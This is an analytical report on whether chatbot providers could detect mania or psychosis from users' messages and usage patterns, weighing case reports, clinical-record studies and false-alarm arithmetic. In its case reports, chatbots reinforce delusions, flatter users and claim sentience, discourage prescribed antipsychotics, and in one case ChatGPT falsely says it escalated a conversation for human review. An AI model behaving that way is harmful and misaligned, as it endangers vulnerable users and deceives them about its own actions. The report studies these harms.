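Many messages that users send to chatbots are too short to analyze. "Make it shorter" has no neighboring sentence to compare it with, while the transcripts in the study by Just and colleagues averaged more than 500 words. A provider could join a user's messages together, but the similarity scores would then leave out the chatbot's half of the conversation. If the chatbot suggests three holiday destinations and the user replies "the second one, but what about vaccines?", the reply makes sense but has little in common with the user's previous message. Comparing each message with the chatbot's last reply might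 work better.

Longer messages often contain text that the user did not write. If someone writes 400 words in a week and pastes in a 600-word letter from a landlord, the landlord wrote 60% of that week's text. A provider could exclude pasted text if its app recorded pasting, but this would miss other people's words that users retype or dictate.

Fiction and role-play are harder to exclude. A writer may spend a month on a character who believes his neighbors are spying on him, and the text would contain the same words as a sincere message. A language model could use context to try to tell the two apart. Excluding everything it labeled as fiction would reduce false alarms, but could also miss a delusion that a user had presented as a story.

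Using a second language affects several measures. Simple clauses were the best predictor of relapse in the study by Dalal and colleagues, but they are also common among people who are still learning a language. In a study by He and colleagues, one measure of word similarity rose with coherence in English but fell with coherence in Chinese, so a bilingual user could appear to change by switching languages. The study by Just and colleagues included only native German speakers.

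Punctuation is another problem, since many people leave it out when they chat. *Towards a scalable approach to assess speech organization across the psychosis-spectrum* compared automatic and manual transcripts of the same speech. Measures that depend on where sentences begin and end agreed least between the two, and for one coherence measure the correlation was only 0.375. If a user stopped typing periods, their measured coherence could change even though their thinking had not.

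Users may also pick up the chatbot's phrasing. Suppose illness lowers someone's coherence score by 0.06, but months of reading the chatbot's orderly paragraphs have raised it by the same amount. The provider would see no change. False alarms can also occur when a company releases a model with a different style and its users' writing shifts in response. Resetting every baseline after a release would prevent some of them, but it would also erase the record of how people wrote before, which a provider would need to notice a first episode that develops over many months.

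## What chatbot logs, case reports and usage figures show

Direct evidence from chatbot users is newer and more limited than the research on phones, wristbands and speech. Most of it comes from retrospective accounts of how people who became ill had used a chatbot. It can suggest what to look for, but it can't show how many people use a chatbot in the same way and stay well.

### Case reports

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then gradually turned to deeply personal questions. Over eight weeks, he developed a severe manic episode. He came to believe he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the US tariffs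 of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

His heavy use began when he had a thesis to write, so a detector that flagged it at the start would also have flagged many other students writing theses. A detector with a rolling four-week baseline would have treated heavy use as normal for him by the second month. The switch from academic to personal questions may have been a better sign, although many people who stay well make the same switch.

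A case from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) developed much faster. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of mania or psychosis who was taking a prescribed stimulant. She first used ChatGPT after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She then spent another sleepless night asking it about her brother, who had died three years earlier, and became convinced that he had left behind a digital version of himself. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital with pressured speech and delusions. ChatGPT's provider would have had very little time to notice a change, and no earlier usage to compare it with.

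She relapsed three months later, after sleeping little during air travel. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulant and resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. This time ChatGPT's provider had a record of her earlier use, but it included her first episode.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a chat transcript. The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over six nights he slept about five hours in total, and he had long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT about what he saw as a spiritual awakening. He was still chatting with it in the emergency department, shortly before doctors detained him.

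During the conversation, he reported insomnia, asked what mania was and asked why he was in the hospital. These messages would have been much easier to interpret than their timing. ChatGPT advised him to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it also played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause than the chatbot.

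| Case | Timing | Sleep | Chatbot use | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munkholm and Østergaard | Mania developed over eight weeks | Not given in the abstract | Intense, at first for a thesis | No drug use or physical illness found |
| Pierre and colleagues, first episode | In the hospital hours after a night of chatting | 36-hour deficit, then a sleepless night | New user | Stimulant, lost sleep |
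| Pierre and colleagues, second episode | Three months later | Limited by air travel | Extensive conversations | Stimulant, lost sleep, no antipsychotic |
| Shah and Morrin | About a week | About five hours over six nights | Prolonged conversations | Four drugs, including alcohol |
| Aquilina | Messages began three months before the hospital visit | None for seven days | Thousands of messages | Fever and confusion, which can have a physical cause |

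*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the last case, that of a 13-year-old girl whose parents found the messages only after they confiscated her phone.

Four of the five episodes involved sleep loss, which fits what clinicians know about mania. But in the UCSF case the sleep loss began before the woman first used a chatbot, and in Shah and Morrin's case it followed heavy drug use. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes another case that coincided with substance-induced psychosis.

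Heavy chatbot use can also begin after the illness does. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already being treated for a first psychotic episode when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Detecting that change would have come too late to warn of the episode, but it might have helped explain why he was not getting better.

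The case reports describe chatbot use mostly in words such as "intense" and "prolonged", so they don't provide a threshold. They are also very selective, because doctors write up patients who used a chatbot heavily and became psychotic, but not heavy users who stayed well.

### Collected reports and health records

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from other people. Delusions appear in 55.1% of the reports, intensive use in 22.7%, loss of sleep in 15.7% and mania in 8.6%. These percentages may partly reflect what people happened to mention, since a user may have slept badly even if nobody reported it.

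Users' accounts differed from other people's. Other people reported intensive use about twice as often as users did (31.1% against 14.7%) and loss of insight nearly three times as often (60.0% against 22.1%). Users more often reported compulsive use and lost sleep. The gap in reported loss of insight is a problem for any safeguard that relies on asking users whether they are well. However, the two groups were describing different cases, and those that alarmed relatives may have been more severe.

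Among users who reported on themselves, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months (59 responses), and the median length of symptoms was 3 months (only 17 responses). If both figures applied to the same people, most would have had months of ordinary use before symptoms began that could serve as a baseline, unlike the woman in the UCSF case.

Clinicians' notes are a better source because someone with training has assessed the patient. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 behavioral health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for words related to AI, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. After reading the notes, they classified 28 patients as having "AI psychosis", which they defined as chatbot use that made psychosis worse.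 Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of patients who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes, and 29% of those whose delusions involved AI but who had no documented chatbot use.

Although 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, the raters judged that a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, so at least 14 of the first episodes were not of this kind. In 18 cases, they judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms. Sixteen of the 28 patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of the 17 in their first psychotic episode must have had an earlier admission, presumably for something else.

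Clinicians may also ask more about daily life when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, which would make them more likely to record chatbot use. If the pattern is real, it makes detection harder, because researchers have built relapse models for diagnosed patients, but a provider would have needed first-episode screening to find most of these people. The study doesn't report how much or at what hours the patients used chatbots.

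A Danish study led by Østergaard prompted reports in early 2026 that chatbot use was linked to worse symptoms in psychiatric patients. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found mentions in the notes of 126 patients and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of them. The most common problem was worsened delusions, with 11 cases, and only a few cases involved mania. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

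The researchers counted cases in which a clinician had written something that suggested harm. They did not compare the symptoms of patients who did and didn't use chatbots, so "linked" is a rather strong word for the result. The number of such notes rose over time, but in *New research*, Aarhus University's statement on the study, Østergaard says greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase. Østergaard also expects that many cases went unrecorded, which is plausible, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots.

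### The logs of 19 users

Moore and colleagues collected chatbot logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Nine users discussed pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, nine discussed whether the chatbot was sentient, and three felt that someone was watching them. One user started by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. A filter that excludes fiction could miss a case like this.

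The researchers developed 28 codes for message content by reading logs and discussing them with a psychiatrist on the team. They then used a version of Google's Gemini to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match. To check the results, members of the team coded 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.613 on a similar scale.

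Agreement was much worse for some codes, with a kappa of only 0.08 for messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities. The model also flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82. That means 38% of the flags were wrong even in logs chosen because they contained delusions, and the share would probably be higher among ordinary users. Moore and colleagues say their codes can't be used to classify whether a log is delusional, and recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review.

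The finding on conversation length is the closest to usage metadata. For each message, Moore and colleagues estimated how much longer the conversation would continue, and compared messages with and without a given code at the same relative position in a conversation. Conversations continued more than twice as long after romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot, and also continued longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The researchers suggest that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

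The method probably cannot show what happened after a message. If relative position means the share of the conversation already over, a message at the halfway point has 100 messages after it in a 200-message conversation and 20 in a 40-message conversation, solely because the first conversation is longer. The safer reading is that romantic messages and claims of sentience tend to occur in long conversations.

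Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. The mean was 82, so a small number of very long conversations must have raised it. A rule based on the length of a single conversation would have missed most of these conversations. The users' totals look more unusual, averaging about 250 conversations and 20,600 messages per person. But the study had no comparison group, and some programmers or novelists may well send as many messages.

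A provider could also monitor the chatbot's messages. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages. By counting such messages, a provider could find conversations that had gone wrong without diagnosing anyone. It would still need to know how often the same chatbot sends such messages to people who are well.

### Allan Brooks's million words

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes a single case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read the transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which encouraged Brooks for nearly a month in May 2025 to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. The transcripts contain over a million words, or more than 33,000 a day. That total includes ChatGPT's replies, so it is a poor measure of how much Brooks wrote. A provider that used word counts to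 look for pressured speech would have to count the user's words separately.

Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, which suggests that the company could have noticed the problem with methods it already had. But the flags concern the chatbot's behavior, not Brooks's state of mind, and a tool that flags many messages in one delusional conversation may also flag many in ordinary ones. One log is not enough to calculate the tools' specificity.

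Brooks also reported the problem himself, a signal that required no inference. When he realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT that it needed to be reported to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm and received instructions on how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Only people who have regained some insight can report themselves, so these reports would not work as an early warning, but a company could use them to choose which logs to study.

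### Long sessions and symptoms

McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026), in *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, took a different approach and compared usage patterns with symptoms. They studied 112 users of Mental, an app marketed mainly to men that offers conversations with an AI therapist. All had completed at least five sessions. The researchers divided them into four groups using two measures:

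- Alpha (α) describes how a person's session lengths are distributed. The researchers called users with a low α "extended" and those with a high α "brief".
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, describes how unevenly a person's use is spread across days. It is 0 if use is the same every day and close to 1 if nearly all of it falls on a few days. The researchers called high values "episodic" and low values "consistent".

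In the table, minutes per session are each group's average total time divided by its average number of sessions. Depression scores run from 0 to 24 and anxiety scores from 0 to 21.

| Group | Users | Average sessions | Minutes per session | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended, episodic | 25 | 29.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Extended, consistent | 31 | 63.9 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
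| Brief, episodic | 31 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Brief, consistent | 25 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

The researchers conclude that people with longer, clustered sessions had the fewest symptoms. If so, a provider that treated long sessions as a sign of risk would have flagged the healthiest group and missed the least healthy one, whose members used the app briefly but regularly. One explanation is that people who feel bad keep returning for quick reassurance.

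The labels are questionable, though, because the "extended, episodic" group spent the least time per session, about 12 minutes. A user's α depends on how their sessions compare with a minimum length. If that minimum was each user's own shortest session, someone whose sessions all lasted 30 minutes would have a very high α and be labelled "brief". A low α might then mean that session lengths varied a lot, not that they were long.

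"Clustered" may be misleading too. If someone uses the app equally on k out of n days and not at all on the others, the Gini coefficient is 1 − k/n. Six days of use out of 100 gives 0.94, the average in the healthiest group, whether those days fall in a single week or more than two weeks apart. The healthiest group may have been people who opened the app only occasionally. Some may have stopped using it because they felt better, since former users could take part. Whether the group's use was clustered or occasional, the table does not support a rule that longer sessions mean more risk.

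McAlister and colleagues are rightly cautious about their findings. When they included everyone with at least two sessions, the groups explained only 2% of the variation in anxiety, down from 18%. The usage data went back as far as October 2024, while the symptom questions covered only the two weeks before a survey in early 2026. The researchers work for a company that the app's developer paid for scientific services.

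The study provides even less evidence about mania. It did not measure mania or psychosis, and people in a manic episode may score low on depression. Users chose session lengths of about 8, 15 or 30 minutes, and the researchers discarded anything over 240 minutes as a probable error. That rule would have removed all-night conversations, which might be the most relevant sessions. The Gini coefficient also doesn't depend on the order of days, so it can't distinguish seven intense days in a row from seven equally intense days scattered over a year.

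The evidence on amount of use is mixed, but *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites surveys that suggest a link between heavier chatbot use and worse mental health. It argues that risk develops over days or weeks and rarely at a single tipping point. This is a reason to track how each person's use changes rather than compare people by their average session, but nobody has yet tested this approach on chatbot users with mania.

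### Symptom, cause or amplifier

In López González's article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training and one of the doctors who reported the UCSF case, describes three ways heavy chatbot use could be related to psychosis. It could be a symptom, it could cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or it could make people already predisposed to psychosis become ill sooner or more severely.

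Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. Counting the showers could give an early sign of the mania, even though they don't cause it. If heavy chatbot use is also a symptom, a chatbot provider should look for changes from a person's usual use. The provider would get no warning before the illness began to affect behavior, and would miss people whose mania showed in other ways, such as frequent showers. Heavy use can also be a symptom of other conditions. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Sarma mentions a patient with health worries who gives ChatGPT the same prompt 20 times a day.

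If chatbot use can cause psychosis, it is a risk factor like lack of sleep or some drugs, and heavy use might come well before any symptoms. Providers would then need to consider total use as well as changes in use, because someone who had chatted for eight hours a day for months could be at risk even though this was normal for them. Most heavy users would presumably still stay well, so most flags based on total use alone would be wrong. Changing how the chatbot responds to everyone might be more effective, and it requires no detector. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger an episode in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but is not certain.

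*Chatbots and delusions* proposes four ways in which a chatbot might contribute to mania: it could reinforce elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, fuel hypersexuality or deprive the user of sleep. Any of these would create a feedback loop. For example, if chatbot use does deprive users of sleep, overnight use is both a sign of mania and something that makes it worse. If a chatbot can worsen mania, its provider would need to track its replies as well as the user's messages, and responding early could do more good than if heavy use were only a symptom.

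Single cases can't establish what role a chatbot played in an episode. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum says it may be hard to tell in such cases whether the chatbot triggered the episode or amplified one that was already emerging. Even if heavy use came first, the increase in chatting could itself be the first sign of the prodrome. The Vanderbilt ratings, which favor amplification, don't help much either, because Bergson and colleagues counted only patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. That definition largely excluded people for whom heavy use was only a symptom.

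Changes of model might provide better evidence. Cases should become less common when a company replaces a flattering model with a more skeptical one if the chatbot's behavior contributes to psychosis, but not if heavy use is only a symptom. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases were recorded after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem also grew during that time. The woman in the UCSF case had her second episode while using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues note that her delusions arose that time largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which supports the symptom explanation. However, lost sleep, the stimulant and the lack of an antipsychotic could all have contributed.

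### The UCSF and Stanford study

Researchers at UCSF and Stanford University are planning to match patients' chat logs with their medical records. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict an acute mental health crisis. The researchers want to know, for example, whether people use different words or talk more or less when they are depressed, manic or psychotic. According to UCSF Magazine, the team was inviting patients from UCSF's psychiatric clinics to send in their logs in fall 2026. The team had not reported any results.

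This design could fill several gaps in the existing evidence. Clinical records would provide diagnoses and approximate dates of episodes, and old logs could show how patients wrote before anyone knew they were ill. If enough patients contributed logs from both well and ill periods, the researchers could test whether a person's usage changes with illness and how long before an episode the change begins. They could also check whether usage during mania differs from usage during depression or anxiety, which the case reports cannot show.

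The results would still apply mainly to people who receive psychiatric care and are willing to share their conversations. Patients with paranoid delusions may be especially reluctant to share theirs. Onset dates would also be uncertain if they came from routine appointments, as they did in several of the phone studies. To estimate how often a marker would flag people who are well, the researchers would need logs from users outside the clinics, including heavy users and people who work at night.

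## False alarms when a whole user base is screened

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The company calls this an initial analysis and warns that the figures may change materially. ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. At the same rate, about 840,000 of those users would show possible signs in a given week.

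To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to the signs of serious conditions such as psychosis and mania, and of milder problems such as isolated delusions. Its system then looked for those signs in real conversations. The 0.07% is therefore itself the output of a detector, and the post does not mention any correction for the detector's mistakes. Such a correction would be simple if OpenAI had published the precision and recall:

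true share = flagged share × precision / recall.

With a precision of 30% and a recall of 80%, the true share of users whose messages show signs of mania or psychosis would be 0.026%. With a precision of 80% and a recall of 30%, it would be 0.19%, about seven times as high. Neither figure would include people who were ill but wrote nothing that showed it, such as someone in a manic episode who only asked for recipes.

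In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, in a population of one million, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 99 of the 100 sick people and about 10,000 healthy ones.

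### How definitions change the count

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. A real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem in 0.21% of the conversations, but 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health in some way. Neither figure estimates psychosis or mania, but OpenAI's number could also change a great deal if the company defined "possible signs" differently.

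False alarms may account for much of the higher figure. On 370 hand-labeled conversations, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. At that specificity, it would flag about 5% of conversations even if none concerned mental health, which is slightly more than it flagged in the whole collection. Its specificity there must therefore have been at least slightly above 95%, and the test's margin of error of about two percentage points could explain a small difference. The published accuracy figures imply that the classifier flagged about 14% of the test conversations, nearly three times its rate in the collection. This is odd for a random sample, and the researchers may have tested a broader label than the one they counted.

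In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million December 2025 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them. Conversations received this rating when Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information. The figure therefore counts conversations and describes the chatbot's behavior, unlike OpenAI's older, nearly identical figure. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, but that category covers any acute crisis.

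OpenAI's estimate is over a year old, but it is still the closest available figure to the one a provider would need, so the calculations below treat 700 per million as the true number of cases.

### What the study accuracies would mean per million users

The table applies different levels of accuracy to a million weekly users, 700 of whom are ill. The named rows use accuracy results from the phone and wearable studies, and the other rows are hypothetical.

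| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and colleagues, phone data | 0.25 | 0.88 | 175 | 119,900 | 0.15% |
| Combined CrossCheck model | 0.56 | 0.81 | 392 | 189,900 | 0.21% |
| Lipschitz and colleagues, Fitbit | 0.80 | 0.90 | 560 | 99,900 | 0.56% |
| Hypothetical | 0.77 | 0.88 | 539 | 119,900 | 0.45% |
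| Hypothetical | 0.77 | 0.99 | 539 | 10,000 | 5.1% |
| Hypothetical | 0.77 | 0.9995 | 539 | 500 | 52% |

With the accuracy that Adler and colleagues reported, a detector would miss three quarters of cases. If it screened 1.2 billion users, of whom 0.07% were ill, it would raise about 144 million false alarms a week, and only about one flag in 690 would be correct. A flagged user would be twice as likely to be ill as a randomly chosen one, but that probability would still be only about 0.14%.

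In the review by Ghelfi and colleagues, the highest sensitivity (0.77) and the highest specificity (0.88) came from different models.

For half the flags to be right at a sensitivity of 0.77, the detector could raise no more than 539 false alarms among 999,300 well users. That is a false alarm rate of about one in 1,850, which means a specificity of about 99.95%. Confirming such a figure would take a much larger study than any of those on relapse. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.05%, researchers would need to test about 6,000 well people and get no false alarms, and Cohen's team had only 56 healthy volunteers.

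These specificities might not hold for ordinary users, because researchers measured them mostly in patients. People with steady habits might trigger fewer alarms, and new parents or people who work irregular shifts might trigger more. But the false alarm rate would have to fall 240-fold, from 12% to 0.05%, before most flags were right.

First episodes of psychosis are even harder to screen for, because only about five occur per million people each week. In a week of screening a million people, a detector with 77% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity would find about four of them and raise 500 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

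Detectors that read the messages have the same problem. Shimgekar and colleagues tested their classifier of delusion-related language on Reddit posts, half of them from forums on topics such as paranoia, and reported 94% precision and 88% recall. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the other half. If it screened one text from each of a million users with the same error rates, it would find 616 of the 700 cases but also flag about 56,000 other people, and its precision would fall to about 1%.

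The drop is similar for single messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used a language model to label messages that endorsed a delusion in the logs of 19 people who had reported harm from chatbots. For the users' messages, its precision was 0.67 and its recall 0.80. It labeled 15.3% of those messages as delusional, which implies that it wrongly labeled about 6% of the messages that were not. At the same error rates across all of ChatGPT, where 0.01% of messages show possible signs, only about one label in 700 would be right. The error rate would probably be lower for requests to fix a spreadsheet than for long conversations about physics and consciousness, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower to make the labels reliable. Such a low error rate may not be measurable, because human raters agreed only moderately on which messages were delusional.

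### Checking the same people every week

A provider would probably check its users repeatedly, so false alarms would accumulate. Suppose a detector has a specificity of 99% each week and its errors are independent from one week to the next. Over a year, 41% of well users would receive at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵²). At a weekly specificity of 99.95%, the share falls to 2.6%, or about 26,000 in every million well users. If the 99% applied to daily checks instead, 97% of well users would receive a false alarm within the year.

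False alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a nurse on night shifts or a horror writer would trigger the detector repeatedly. In the extreme case, the same 1% of users would receive a false alarm every week and nobody else would receive any. There would still be about 520,000 false alarms a year per million users, as with independent errors, but they would fall on 10,000 people instead of about 407,000. The true number of people affected would lie somewhere in between. Personal baselines might help the night-shift nurse, but they would do little for someone whose schedule keeps changing.

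Repeated checks also give a detector more chances to catch an episode. With a weekly sensitivity of 0.25, it would catch 68% of four-week episodes at least once, again assuming independence. But with a weekly specificity of 0.88, it would also flag 40% of well users at least once in the same four weeks. A flag during that period would then multiply the odds of illness by only 1.7, compared with 2.1 for a single week.

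### Screening people who have enrolled

The most reliable way to improve precision is to screen a group in which episodes are more common. A provider could invite people diagnosed with bipolar disorder or a psychotic disorder to turn on monitoring. If 1,000 people enroll and 50 of them (5%) are in or near an episode at a given time, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.88 would flag about 39 of those 50 and 114 of the other 950. About 25% of its flags would be correct, compared with 0.45% across the whole user base.

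Both assumptions are generous. Even among CrossCheck's high-risk patients, the share was only 3.7%. At a prevalence of 5%, and with the model's actual accuracy, about 13% of the combined CrossCheck model's flags would be correct. Someone who had asked for the warnings and knew how often they were wrong might accept that rate.

Voluntary enrollment doesn't help people who don't know they are at risk. Most of the patients with "AI psychosis" at Vanderbilt were in their first psychotic episode, and few such people would have had a reason to sign up. People may also turn monitoring off as they become manic, if they feel better than ever and see no need for it.

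### Combining signals

A provider could also wait until several signals appear together. Each signal multiplies the odds of illness (the probability that a user is ill divided by the probability that they aren't) by its likelihood ratio, which was about 2 for most of the phone models. At a prevalence of 0.07%, the odds start at about 1 to 1,430, so reaching even odds requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,430. Eleven independent signals with a ratio of 2 would be enough, since 2¹¹ is 2,048.

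Chatbot signals are not independent. A deadline can make a student write at night, have longer sessions and send more messages. Once a provider knows the student was up all night, the long session is much less surprising and so adds little evidence.

Suppose that night use and long sessions each occur in 40% of ill users and 10% of well users in a given week. Each signal then has a likelihood ratio of 4 (40% divided by 10%). Multiplying the two ratios gives 16, but this is correct only if the signals are independent within each group, so that both occur in 16% of ill users (0.4 × 0.4) and 1% of well users (0.1 × 0.1). If instead half of the well users who are active at night also have long sessions, both signals occur in 5% of well users. If 60% of the ill users who are active at night also have long sessions, both occur in 24% of ill users. The combined ratio is then 4.8 (24% divided by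 5%).

| Per million users | Ill, both signals | Well, both signals | Combined likelihood ratio | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signals | 112 | 9,993 | 16 | 1.1% |
| Correlated signals | 168 | 49,965 | 4.8 | 0.3% |

The long sessions now multiply the odds by only 1.2 instead of 4. A provider that assumed independence would overestimate the probability of illness by a factor of more than three, and the error would grow with every correlated signal it added.

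Combining detectors can still work. The two CrossCheck models had likelihood ratios of about 1.7 each and a combined ratio of 2.9, which is somewhat optimistic but matches the product of the two ratios. But in the Canadian ring study, adding sensor data to patients' own ratings did not usefully improve detection. The most useful additional signal for a chatbot provider would be one whose innocent causes differ from those of the signals it already uses. A deadline can explain both night use and long sessions, but not a user writing that they no longer need sleep.

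### Adding a second check

Another option is to use a cheap detector to choose which users to examine more closely. Sharma and colleagues did this with conversations, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard the clearly irrelevant ones and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the rest. The first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the larger model never rated the others.

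Suppose the first detector has a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.99. Per million users, it flags 539 who are ill and about 10,000 who are well. If a second check then correctly flags 90% of those ill users and clears 95% of the well ones, 485 ill users and 500 well ones remain, so about half of the final flags are right. The combined specificity is 99.95%, much higher than that of either check alone.

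A second check reduces false alarms only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first detector flags a novelist for writing a paranoid narrator, another language model reading the same pages may make the same mistake. A check that uses new information, such as asking how the user has been sleeping, would be more likely to catch the error.

Human reviewers could also make different mistakes from the software, but they would have too much to read. The first detector in this example would send them about 10,500 people per million each week, or 12.6 million people at ChatGPT's size. At five minutes per person, that would take about 26,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that already can't keep up with the disturbing content.

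Screening only users who enroll would make human review more manageable. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that combines enrollment with human review. Adults can name someone whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a concern.

### When a weak signal is enough to act on

Whether a 0.15% or a 25% chance of illness is enough to justify a response depends on the response. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is ill. Let B be the benefit of responding to someone who is ill, compared with doing nothing, and C the harm of responding to someone who is well. On average, responding does more good than harm if

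pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the provider should act when

p > C / (B + C).

If the benefit and the harm are equally large, the provider should act only when the user is more likely than not to be ill. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the threshold for acting falls to 1%. If it is 999 times the harm, the threshold is 0.1%, which even a flag with the accuracy of Adler's model would meet.

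A provider can therefore act on weak signals when the response would do very little harm to a well user, such as making the chatbot a little slower to praise grand plans. Contacting a relative could embarrass or frighten a well user, so it would require a far higher probability of mania or psychosis, and calling the police would require a higher one still. A provider could set several thresholds and move to a more intrusive response only as the evidence accumulates.

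This argument for weak detectors has a limit, because a response that does little enough harm may be worth giving to everyone. With the accuracy of Adler's model, a flagged user has a 0.15% chance of being ill and an unflagged user a 0.06% chance. The flag affects the decision only if the threshold for responding lies between those two numbers, so the benefit must be between about 690 and 1,700 times the harm. Below that range the provider should respond to no one, and above it to everyone. In the example of enrolled patients, the probabilities are 25% for flagged users and 1.4% for unflagged ones, so the flag matters when the benefit is between about 3 and 73 times the harm. That is a much wider range, and it probably includes more of the responses a provider would consider.

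Applying the rule also requires the user's actual probability of illness, which a detector's score usually isn't. A classifier trained on equal numbers of ill and well people may give a user a score of 0.9. Even if that score is accurate for the training mix, the same user's probability of illness is only about 0.6% in a population where 0.07% of people are ill. A provider that compared 0.9 with its threshold would therefore act far too readily.

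B and C are harder to estimate. OpenAI tested for something like C when it gave ChatGPT short notes about earlier signs of risk, which for now cover only self-harm and harm to others. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without the notes. This suggests the average harm is small, but an average could hide serious annoyance among the few people the system repeatedly misclassifies.

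B depends on how well the response works. It may be small if the warning comes late or the user ignores it, and it could be negative if, for example, a message about mental health convinces a paranoid user that the company is watching them. If a response does nothing for people who are ill, B is zero and the threshold is 100%, so even a perfect detector would not justify using it.

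## What chatbot companies already detect

OpenAI and Anthropic train their chatbots to respond to signs of mania and psychosis in what people write. Neither company describes a system that looks for these conditions in usage metadata. However, OpenAI uses the times of day when people chat to help estimate their age, and it changes ChatGPT's behavior based on that estimate. The table lists the main systems the two companies had described by late 2026.

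| System | Input | What it looks for | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
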